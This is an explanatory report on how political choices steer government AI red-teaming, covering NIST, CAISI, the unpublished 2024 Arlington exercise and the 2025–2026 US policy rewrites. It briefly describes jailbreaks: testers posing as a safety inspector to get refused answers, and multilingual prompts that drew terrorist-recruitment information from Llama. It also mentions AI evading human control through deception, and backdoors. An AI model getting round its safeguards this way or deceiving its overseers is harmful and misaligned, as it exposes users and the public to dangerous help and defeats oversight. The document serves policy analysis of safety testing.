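# How political priorities shape which AI risks get red-teamed

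## How officials can steer the testing of AI

Governments test artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities and for flaws, and officials decide what the testers look for. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have each run a public body that does this testing, and the European Union has drawn up a list of risks that the makers of the largest models (the trained programs behind chatbots) must themselves assess. Because testers cannot examine everything, officials may have them spend a month on whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon and no time on whether the same model marks down job applicants with foreign names.

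Officials may have good reasons to test AI for chemical weapons risks rather than discrimination. A chemical attack could kill thousands, and states hold secret knowledge about such weapons that few outside testers have. But an official might make the same choice because results on discrimination would embarrass a minister, and the two cases look the same from outside.

A testing agenda is the set of choices about which risks to examine, which models to test, who does the testing and what the public learns about it. Accountable officials can legitimately set priorities by deciding which questions public testers should answer first. Politicization means altering the questions, the findings or their release to support a policy or avoid displeasing those in power.

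### Red-teaming and evaluation

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. Red-teaming is a looser kind of evaluation, borrowed from computer security. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it as methodically probing a system as an adversary would. AI testers also act as careless users who cause harm unintentionally.

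Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-teaming can require special access to the model and may miss whole classes of risk, and researchers have questioned whether its results are reliable and reproducible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes a lack of consensus among practitioners on the scope, structure and criteria of an exercise. This matters for politics because, without an agreed standard, the people who commission a test will decide how to run it.

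In an invented example, an agency wants to know whether a new model gives a person with ordinary college chemistry more help in making a toxic agent than a search engine does. It gives sixty volunteers two days each to write a production plan, thirty using the model and thirty using only the web. Chemists who do not know which group a plan came from judge that nine of the plans written with the model would work, compared with four of those written without it. A red team also poses as a safety inspector and persuades the model to answer requests it had refused. The agency reports that the model gives novices some help and that users can get past its safeguards simply by lying about who they are.

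### Seven decisions

Even this small test depends on several choices. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions that any team should settle: what it is testing, what safeguards are already in place, which threat and which vulnerability it is looking for, what will count as success, and what measures will follow. In a public body, a superior can decide most of these questions, even though they sound technical, and also controls the budget and the press office. Each of these powers is a way to steer the testing agenda.

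| Decision | How someone might steer it |
|---|---|
| Which hazards | The agency pays for tests on chemical weapons and for none on discrimination. |
| Which models | Testers examine foreign companies' models and leave domestic ones alone. |
| Who tests, and with what money | A ministry hires four chemists for a week and no one who knows how to get past a model's refusals. |
| What counts as a dangerous result | A director sets the alarm at twenty workable plans out of thirty, so nine raises none. |
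| How the findings are worded | An editor replaces "the model more than doubled the number of workable plans" with "most users failed even with the model's help". |
| What the agency publishes | It releases the results on one company's model and files away those on another's. |
| What anyone does about the findings | The developer receives a letter, and nobody checks whether it mended the safeguard. |

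Officials can steer a test as much by choosing the testers as by choosing the hazard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model may use can all change the outcome significantly. Most testing also takes place only in English, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes, so testers may never find a flaw that appears in Swahili, even if nobody intended to leave it out.

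The two sentences about the workable plans are both true, but a statistician would add that if the model made no difference, a gap at least that wide between two groups of thirty would still appear by chance about one time in five. An honest report needs all three statements, and an editor who keeps only one changes the message without changing a number. *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 chapter by Paul Pillar, who had spent 28 years at the CIA, describes a Vietnam War case in which officials changed the message by narrowing the definition of enemy strength. The US military command was determined to keep the estimate below a certain figure, so the negotiators agreed to leave out certain militias that intelligence officers had thought should be counted. Readers had to turn to the footnotes and back pages for the fuller picture.

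Publication is harder to judge because there are legitimate reasons for secrecy. A report that explains how the volunteers made their plans work also gives readers instructions for carrying them out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* repeats a warning from earlier work on red-teaming that people may share less about the weaknesses they know of if they expect a red team's findings to be treated as an audit.

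### Why an untested risk stays hidden

Of the seven, the choice of hazards has the effects that are hardest to notice afterwards. If testers look for a danger and an official suppresses the result, someone may still leak the document or demand its release. If nobody looks, there is no document to find, and people take the lack of evidence as a sign that there is no risk.

A briefing paper can say there is no evidence of a dangerous flaw in a model whether testers looked carefully, hurriedly or not at all, but the chance that the flaw exists differs in each case. Suppose an official initially puts that chance at 20 percent. If testers find nothing using a method that would catch the flaw 90 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance drops to about 2 percent. If they find nothing using a hurried method that would catch it only 30 percent of the time, the chance drops to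 about 15 percent. With no test, it stays at 20 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

The error also reinforces itself. Officials dividing next year's budget look at what testers found this year, and a hazard with forty reports seems to deserve more money than one with none. Pillar describes a leader who keeps asking about a subject, receives a steady flow of reports on it, and concludes that there must be something there, forgetting that the leader's own interest produced the reports. It follows that a leader who never asks about a subject receives no reports on it and takes their absence as reassurance.

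*How Political Power Is Capturing Knowledge Systems and Manufacturing Structural Ignorance*, a Tech Policy Press article about American public health agencies, takes the idea of "structural ignorance" from historians of science such as Robert Proctor. This kind of ignorance comes about when someone changes the institutions that produce knowledge. For example, a government that has dismissed its only specialists on discrimination will have no new findings on the subject to suppress. Many neglected risks are surely trivial, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes practitioners' ambition to map the whole "harm surface" of a system, which is beyond any budget. But a lack of findings about an untested risk does not show whether the risk is serious or trivial.

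### What politicization means

AI testing is too new for much scholarship on political interference in it, but there is a great deal on political interference in intelligence analysis. Intelligence analysts are in a similar position to government testers, because both work for people whose plans an honest finding may spoil. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Joshua Rovner, 2008) defines politicization as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". Pillar defines it more broadly, as any loss of objectivity for policy or political ends, whether in the intelligence itself or in how leaders use it.

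Officials can steer findings by direct order. Julia Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls that when she was a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, a general took her seat, deleted the graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest because he was due to speak to the president within the hour. Rovner also puts appointments in this category, since a leader who picks a like-minded chief does not need to pressure anyone. Pillar, Rovner and Curlee all think open orders are the rarest form of steering. Such orders plainly break the rules, so officers find them easier to resist, and they can end in scandal.

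Officials can put pressure on analysts without saying anything to them. Analysts read the newspapers and know what their superiors hope to hear. This may do little harm when the evidence is strong, but it is often weak. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from murky intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency historian later called it an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration plainly wanted them to conclude that the attack had happened. They did, and later research suggests that they were wrong. Pillar adds that managers tend to ask harder questions about a draft that will annoy the leadership than about one that will please it. Their staff learn to soften unwelcome drafts or never to start them. An AI test result such as nine plans against four is ambiguous enough for testers to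 give in to the same pressure.

**Selective questions.** An intelligence service can investigate only a small fraction of what it legitimately could, so the choice of questions shapes the answer even when analysts treat each one fairly. In the months before the Iraq war, for instance, the Bush administration repeatedly asked for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Pillar argues that the sheer quantity of material creates an impression, whatever its quality.

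**Selective release.** Leaders publish the parts of an assessment that help them, and their opponents can do the same. Michael Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, complains that scholars have hardly studied this. In his example, from 1969, Senator J. William Fulbright announced that what the CIA director had told him in closed session about Soviet missiles did not sound like what the secretary of defense was telling the public. The secretary could not rebut this without declassifying the estimate and exposing its sources.

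**Bias from the analysts' own culture.** John Gentry, writing for Centrum Balticum, blames the diversity policies of Presidents Obama and Biden for planting an ideology in the American agencies. Most of his evidence concerns hiring, promotion and the mood in the office. He concedes that there is less information about the effect on analysis, where his one clear case is a preference for the phrase "violent extremism" over any mention of Islam. Warner has a stronger example. From 1965 to 1970 CIA economists wrongly insisted, despite growing signs to the contrary, that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. The CIA's historian interviewed those involved and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to widen the war. A testing institute could develop a similar slant if most of its staff joined out of fear of one danger.

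### Where the scholars disagree

Pillar, Warner, Betts and Gentry disagree about who politicizes intelligence. Pillar expects analysts to do it less often than the leaders they serve, because analysts take professional pride in being objective. Warner replies that politicization is risky for leaders too, and they do it anyway. Richard Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, judges that abuse by the Trump administration far outweighs any lapses by intelligence staff, while Gentry sees the staff as the ones fighting a political war. In an article covered by the Washington Free Beacon, Gentry named Pillar among the former officers who had broken an old taboo by airing liberal views in attacks on Trump.

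Writers also disagree about how often politicization occurs. Pillar expects that knowing leaders' wishes has some influence on most judgments. Betts holds that until recently, with manageable exceptions, the American system kept policymakers' pressure out. They disagree less than it seems, because Betts means pressure, while Pillar includes the effects of simply knowing what leaders want, even adjustments that analysts would not notice themselves making. Warner thinks a definition that broad is dangerous because partisans can use it against any policy they dislike. He would keep the word for the shading of findings to suit a preference. Roger Pielke (2025), in *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*, accepts that some politicization is always present and is alarmed only when it produces avoidably flawed intelligence and avoidable bad outcomes. That standard is sensible for historians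 but works poorly for anyone who has to judge an agenda before the outcome is known.

Curlee and Rovner also disagree about cherry-picking. Curlee lists it as a type of politicization. Rovner classifies it by purpose, calling it politicization when a leader picks only agreeable reports as a signal to the analysts, and neglect when the leader just wants support for a decision already made.

Robert Jervis doubted that outsiders can tell whether a politician is checking that the analysts did their work or demanding a different answer. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010) reports that he suspected the verdict often depends on which side of the underlying debate one is on. Mark Lowenthal, quoted in a review in The American Interest (2007), said that those who allege politicization are sometimes the "losers in bureaucratic battles".

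### Four questions to ask of an agenda

Jervis's doubt is a reason to look at arrangements before motives, because outsiders can often check arrangements but not motives. They can use four questions, drawn from the patterns above, to tell most cases of priority-setting from most cases of politicization.

1. Did officials state a reason for the choice, in terms that others can dispute?
2. Would they run the same test whatever answer they expected?
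3. Could the testers release an unwelcome result?
4. Can the testers raise a risk that nobody asked about?

The second question addresses the double standard that Pillar saw in how managers handled drafts. The fourth is modeled on *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay from the American foreign policy institute FPRI. In the essay's account of good relations between leaders and analysts, intelligence officials can suggest questions that policymakers ought to be asking.

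Suppose an agency spends a month testing AI models for chemical weapons risks and no time testing them for discrimination. Its director has published the reason, which is that other regulators can test for discrimination but no one else has the weapons expertise. The agency runs its chemical test on every leading model, including those of companies the government favours. It once reported little danger a week after the minister had warned of catastrophe. Its staff may spend a tenth of their time on risks they choose. This is priority-setting, and a citizen who thinks discrimination matters more should take the argument to the legislature.

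Now suppose a second agency has identical spending, but its director gave no reason for the priorities, work on discrimination stopped when an early draft looked bad for a favoured company, and staff have learned not to propose more of it. When a government changes a testing body's mission, as the United States did in 2025 with CAISI, its AI testing center, the new list of hazards alone is therefore not enough to tell which of the two agencies the body resembles.

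The questions have limits. An official's stated reason can be a pretext. The second question concerns tests that never took place, so the answer has to come from conduct, such as extra rounds of review for unwelcome drafts or work that stopped soon after a bad result. But conduct can be ambiguous too. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director at the CIA, edited analysts' papers closely and sent many back. His supporters thought he was raising standards, while his critics thought he let only hawkish papers through. Rovner uses the case to show how hard indirect manipulation is to measure. The third question needs an exception for findings that would help an attacker, and officials can apply that exception too broadly. The fourth leaves more room for the testers' own convictions, which is the danger that Warner and Gentry point to.

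There is also no neutral agenda to compare with the real one. Ranking a small chance of mass death above a common, lesser injustice is a judgment about what matters, which no experiment can settle. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that social and ethical values belong in responsible inquiry, but that inquiry also has its own norms, which a society must protect if it wants the knowledge. On that view, elected officials may tell testers what to look for and send back work that is sloppy or irrelevant, but they may not dictate the findings. An agenda can pass all four questions and still be bad if the people who set it gave their reasons honestly but were wrong about which danger was coming.

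## The 2023 US order and the red-team report that was not published

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the federal government its first testing agenda for AI. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws begin with harmful or discriminatory outputs, followed by unforeseen behavior and the risks of misuse.

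For the most powerful models the order has a shorter list. It covers large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN weapons, in official shorthand);
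- finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks on a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

Companies building these models had to report to the government. Until officials set a better threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Until official guidance on red-teaming was ready, the companies had to report their red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but only for the dangers they had tested.

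The order lists discrimination first among its examples of flaws but omits it from the results that companies had to report. The reason may be partly legal. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, and bias in hiring is hard to classify as a defense issue.

The order also reflected the Biden administration's political priorities. Its eight principles include support for workers and a commitment to "advancing equity and civil rights", and it cites Biden's earlier order on racial equity. Another president could have chosen different principles and been just as honest about the risks of AI. But Biden gave his reasons in a public document that opponents could criticize and a successor could revoke, so this was ordinary priority-setting by the first of the four questions (did officials state a reason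 that others can dispute?).

### Twelve risks from NIST

The order gave much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. One task was to write a guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. The guide, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024 under the number AI 600-1. Companies may use it or ignore it. It defines twelve risks:

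| Risk in AI 600-1 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from heavy use of computing |
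| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Users who rely on a system too much, avoid it without reason or become attached to it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including mass disinformation |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
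| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data or parts from suppliers that nobody can trace or has checked |

Only the entries on CBRN and information security match dangers that the order singled out for powerful models. The order also singled out evasion of human control, which has no entry. NIST said it had included only risks for which evidence already existed and had left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

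NIST did not apply this rule evenly. In its entry on CBRN weapons, it reported that, according to recent studies, language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did, and that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools. NIST therefore listed one danger that was still mostly in the future and left out another. It may have had good grounds, since researchers had at least run experiments on biological weapons, but it was judging which future dangers deserved attention.

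### Agreements with companies and a task force for national security

The government's own testers worked at CAISI, a center within NIST that was then called the AI Safety Institute. At first, no company had formally agreed to give them its models. In August 2024, CAISI signed agreements with two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, CAISI would receive major new models before and after their public release and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

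By November the two institutes had published a report on the biological abilities of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and how well its safeguards worked. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) found significant shortcomings in both areas. So in the last months of Biden's term, CAISI could publish results awkward for a company whose cooperation it needed.

The same month, CAISI founded a task force called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies had secret knowledge and specialists that CAISI lacked, and they were to run joint red-teaming exercises.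 The announcement lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but not discrimination or disinformation. Government testing was already leaning toward national security before Trump took office. TRAINS continued under Trump, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### The exercise in Arlington

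NIST looked at everyday harms through a different program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), launched on May 28, 2024. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), ARIA was meant to show organizations whether their systems would be "valid, reliable, safe, secure, private or fair" in actual use. It combines red-teaming, tests with fixed prompts, and field tests in which people use a system as they normally would.

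NIST worked on the red-teaming with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. In September and October 2024 they held an online round open to any adult living in the United States. The organizers' paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make one chatbot give harmful food advice, another invent travel information, and a third reveal the endings of films and television shows.

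The thirty highest scorers went on to an exercise at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24–26. One of them, a humanities PhD who described the event in the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, met staff there from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office.

The magazine WIRED revealed the results in August 2025. According to a summary of its story, The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers attacked four systems:

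- Llama, a language model from Meta whose trained parameters anyone can download;
- a platform for building AI models from a company called Anote;
- a generator of video avatars from Synthesia;
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco.

The owners had applied to take part, so a company that expected to do badly could stay away.

The testers worked in two teams, trying to make the systems fail in six categories from an established list of AI risks and judging whether AI 600-1 was a useful guide for red-teaming. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote to it in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The number 139 is hard to interpret without the report because it does not show how many attempts failed,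 how serious the successes were or how they were divided among the four systems.

The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. The Decoder does not name them, but AI 600-1 contains likely candidates. "Human-AI configuration" covers both trusting a system too much and avoiding it without reason, and two testers could easily disagree about whether a friendly reply counts as a failure. On bias, NIST concedes in a footnote that people may disagree about when treating groups differently becomes a harm. The finding was useful to NIST because it concerned the agency's own guide and had an obvious remedy.

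### Why the report did not appear

The testers' report was complete, but NIST did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The participant quoted above confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report had never come out, noted that the time was January 2025, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

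Ordinary delay would explain some of this. Less than three months passed between the exercise and Trump's inauguration, which is not long for a government agency to review a technical report. In January 2025, the White House ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. In February, according to Fortune (2025), news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. With cuts that large expected, a report could easily get lost. But delay is a better explanation for a late report than for one that never appears, and it does not fit what WIRED's sources said about the motive.

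NIST may also have been cautious because the report described exploits that testers had used on products lent by four companies. But an agency can remove the methods and publish the rest, as CAISI could with any test of a dangerous ability. At least one of the companies, Synthesia, publicized the event itself, announcing on its website that its content moderation had withstood a "rigorous" red-team test by NIST and Humane Intelligence. The participant's blog post lists video avatars among the things the testers worked to exploit, and suggests that they had more success than Synthesia claimed. Without the full report, the public could not check the company's claim.

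The political explanation rests mainly on anonymous sources, who did not all suggest the same motive. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity policies. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. The topics of the exercise were awkward for the new administration, which told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove misinformation and diversity from the agency's risk framework. A year after the exercise, the organizers' paper still attributed it to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Synthesia had named NIST in a headline and the paper thanked colleagues at NIST.

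If, as the former employee said, such reports were already hard to release under Biden, fear of Trump cannot be the whole cause, and some of the resistance must have come from inside the agency or from Biden's own appointees. CAISI did publish a report on Claude in the same months, but that report dealt with a national security risk and came from a formal agreement with the developer.

NIST also kept publishing on red-teaming. In November 2025, ten months into Trump's term, it published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The pilot used the same scenarios as the online round, and the instructions to testers, printed in the same NIST report (2025), explain what these stood for. A television spoiler stood in for private or dangerous information, a meal plan that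 ignored someone's diet for harmful bias, and an invented landmark for falsehoods stated with confidence. An ARIA official later told GovCIO Media & Research that the pilot's subjects included misinformation (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In September 2026, NIST issued a manual for planning more evaluations of this kind.

The pilot report's publication rules out a general ban on ARIA's work or on the subject of bias. It also slightly weakens the case that politics held back the Arlington report, because the pilot report took about a year to appear, which makes a slow review more believable. But the Arlington report was much riskier to release. It concerned terrorism, personal data and cyberattacks, and it covered products from known companies. The example results in the pilot report call the products only applications A, B and C, and a headline about a chatbot revealing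 the plot of a sitcom would not embarrass anyone. Either caution or fear would have led a manager to publish the pilot report and withhold the Arlington one.

On this evidence, delay is enough to explain why the report was still unpublished on inauguration day, and fear of the new administration is the most likely reason it stayed unpublished afterward. The agency's review records, with names and dates, could confirm or refute this.

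### Withholding in advance

None of the accounts mentions an order to suppress the report. If WIRED's sources are right, someone at NIST or in the Commerce Department guessed that the next government would dislike it and held it back. This is withholding in advance, in which authors or managers expect displeasure and drop or shelve work without being told to. Pillar described the same habit among intelligence analysts.

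Withholding reports before anyone objects can suppress far more than a censor would. Suppose a manager has ten reports waiting and thinks each has a one-in-ten chance of angering the new leadership and losing the team its budget. Publishing brings the manager little personal benefit, so the manager withholds all ten, although on average only one would have caused trouble. The leadership never learns that the other nine existed, so it cannot say that it would have welcomed them.

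The 2025 Action Plan that told NIST to drop misinformation from its framework also called for the kind of red-teaming that had taken place in Arlington. If the report had been published, Trump's officials might have objected to parts of it and welcomed the rest, including the evidence that AI 600-1 needed revision.

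## How the US testing center's list of risks was rewritten, 2025–2026

In January 2025 Trump replaced Biden's AI order with one that opposed "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI and gave officials 180 days to write a new plan. By the end of September 2026 his administration had rewritten or replaced the main documents that set which risks CAISI and its partners look for. The new versions largely dropped discrimination and misinformation but kept chemical, biological and cyber risks. They also added two political subjects, ideological bias in American models and Chinese influence in foreign ones.

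### The partner agreement of March 2025

CAISI does part of its work through a consortium that started with more than 280 outside organizations. Members sign a research agreement with NIST that describes the skills they should contribute. In early March 2025 NIST sent them a new version. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED story, NIST had cut "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills. It had also cut work on tools for labeling synthetic content and tracing where a picture or text came from, and had added a request to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

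The earlier version had strongly encouraged members to look for models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The article describes the change as an instruction to scientists to remove the old terms from their objectives. WIRED's account is narrower, covering only what NIST asked members to bring. By that account, a university in the consortium could still study discrimination with its own money, but NIST no longer requested the results.

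Some of the new wording echoed the 2024 Republican platform, which, as quoted by The National, criticized Biden's order for imposing "radical left-wing ideas" and promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". A winning party may bring its priorities into an agency, but researchers cannot measure ideological bias until someone decides which outputs count as biased. The administration did not publish principles on that until July.

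### A new name and mission

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The release gave the center six tasks. Its tests of dangerous abilities would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and search the adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden features that let someone take control or trigger harmful behavior).

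Biden's order had named three dangers from the most powerful models: help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. CAISI's new mission kept the first two, though it no longer explicitly mentioned nuclear and radiological weapons. It dropped evasion of human control as a general concern, and the nearest remaining item is "covert, malicious behavior", which CAISI was to look for only in adversaries' systems. The mission introduces its list of risks with "such as", which leaves room for others, but a manager who wants to test an American model for deception has to justify it in a way that isn't required for chemical weapons risks.

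The Commerce Department did not define "demonstrable". The sensible reading is that a small team should spend its time on dangers that an experiment can reveal. NIST had used a similar rule in 2024, when it left speculative risks out of AI 600-1. But someone has to run the first test before anyone can call a risk demonstrable, so the rule favors hazards that are already documented.

The sixth task is unusual for a testing body. CAISI is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. Foreign regulators could cite a bad result for an American model to justify regulating it, so the center now has its own reason to dislike such results.

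Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's main role as more or less unchanged. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Each view fits a different part of the mission. Weapons testing continued, but the new mission does not include watermarks that separate synthetic content from real content, which the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had also wanted to work on (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*).

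### The Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is NIST's general guide for organizations that build or use AI, and AI 600-1 is its companion for generative AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. AI 600-1 does cover false and misleading content, so the administration may have had both documents in mind, or it may have been objecting to the framework's reputation rather than its text.

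NIST was slow to carry out the instruction. Eight months after the plan, its March 27, 2026 slides for its outside advisory committee still listed the revised framework as future work (NIST, 2026).

Beyond its best-known sentence, the plan puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which restores the two categories that the June mission had left unnamed. CAISI is also to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results where appropriate. NIST is to consider turning a program that evaluates deepfake detection into a formal guideline and benchmark, because fake recordings could deceive courts.

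The plan treats loss of control as a research problem. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. It calls for a program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems and resistance to attack. The stated concern is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense. The program could support useful work on models that deceive their operators, but the plan does not list deception among the dangers to test.

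### The order on "woke AI"

On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order covering federal purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that a model not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that developers not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

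The order cites three incidents to support its case. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. Another declined to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third maintained that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three failures can be tested for, and the first is a plain factual error. All three also have the same political slant. A model that slanted its answers toward nationalism would break the neutrality principle too, but the order gives no such example.

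The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance for buyers. Trump required the guidance to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive. Vendors could meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as their evaluations or the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The guidance could exempt national security systems. Agencies then had to write the two principles into new contracts. If a vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem, it would have to pay for removing its model.

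The order gives no testing role to NIST or CAISI. It thus made ideological neutrality a condition of sale without creating a public test for it, and a company may meet part of that condition with paperwork about its own product. The lack of a public test limits the damage a partisan official could do by rigging one, but it also means nobody outside the company has to check whether the model is neutral.

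### The consortium's return and "Super Intelligence"

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium, citing the Action Plan among its reasons, and invited new members. Deputy director Craig Burkhardt said the aim was to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". The consortium now has six working groups. Three work on methods, covering draft testing standards, open questions in evaluation science, and documentation templates. A fourth supports ARIA, the program behind the Arlington exercise, with tools for assessing risks and impacts.

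The fifth group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. NIST included misinformation in this list ten months after the White House told it to delete the topic from another document. BENGAL is meant to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. Officials appear to accept misinformation as a technical fault in a tool the government uses, while objecting to the word as a label for what citizens read.

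The sixth group deals with chemical and biological security. NIST said it was "restarting" this group, which means the consortium's work had also lapsed on a risk the administration prioritizes. Political disfavor cannot explain that lapse, so outsiders should be careful about blaming politics whenever work on a risk stops.

The last change was to vocabulary. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, and on September 29, 2026, he signed an order telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the order's instruction that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. *Trump orders US agencies to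 call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The current mission statement on its NIST page repeats the June 2025 text almost word for word, with an identical list of risks. "SI" has replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" has replaced two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The page still includes an article on cheating in "AI agent evaluations" and a report under the old name CAISI.

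Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that mixed usage of this kind is common across the government. She adds that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. A program that recommends films therefore counts as Super Intelligence. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

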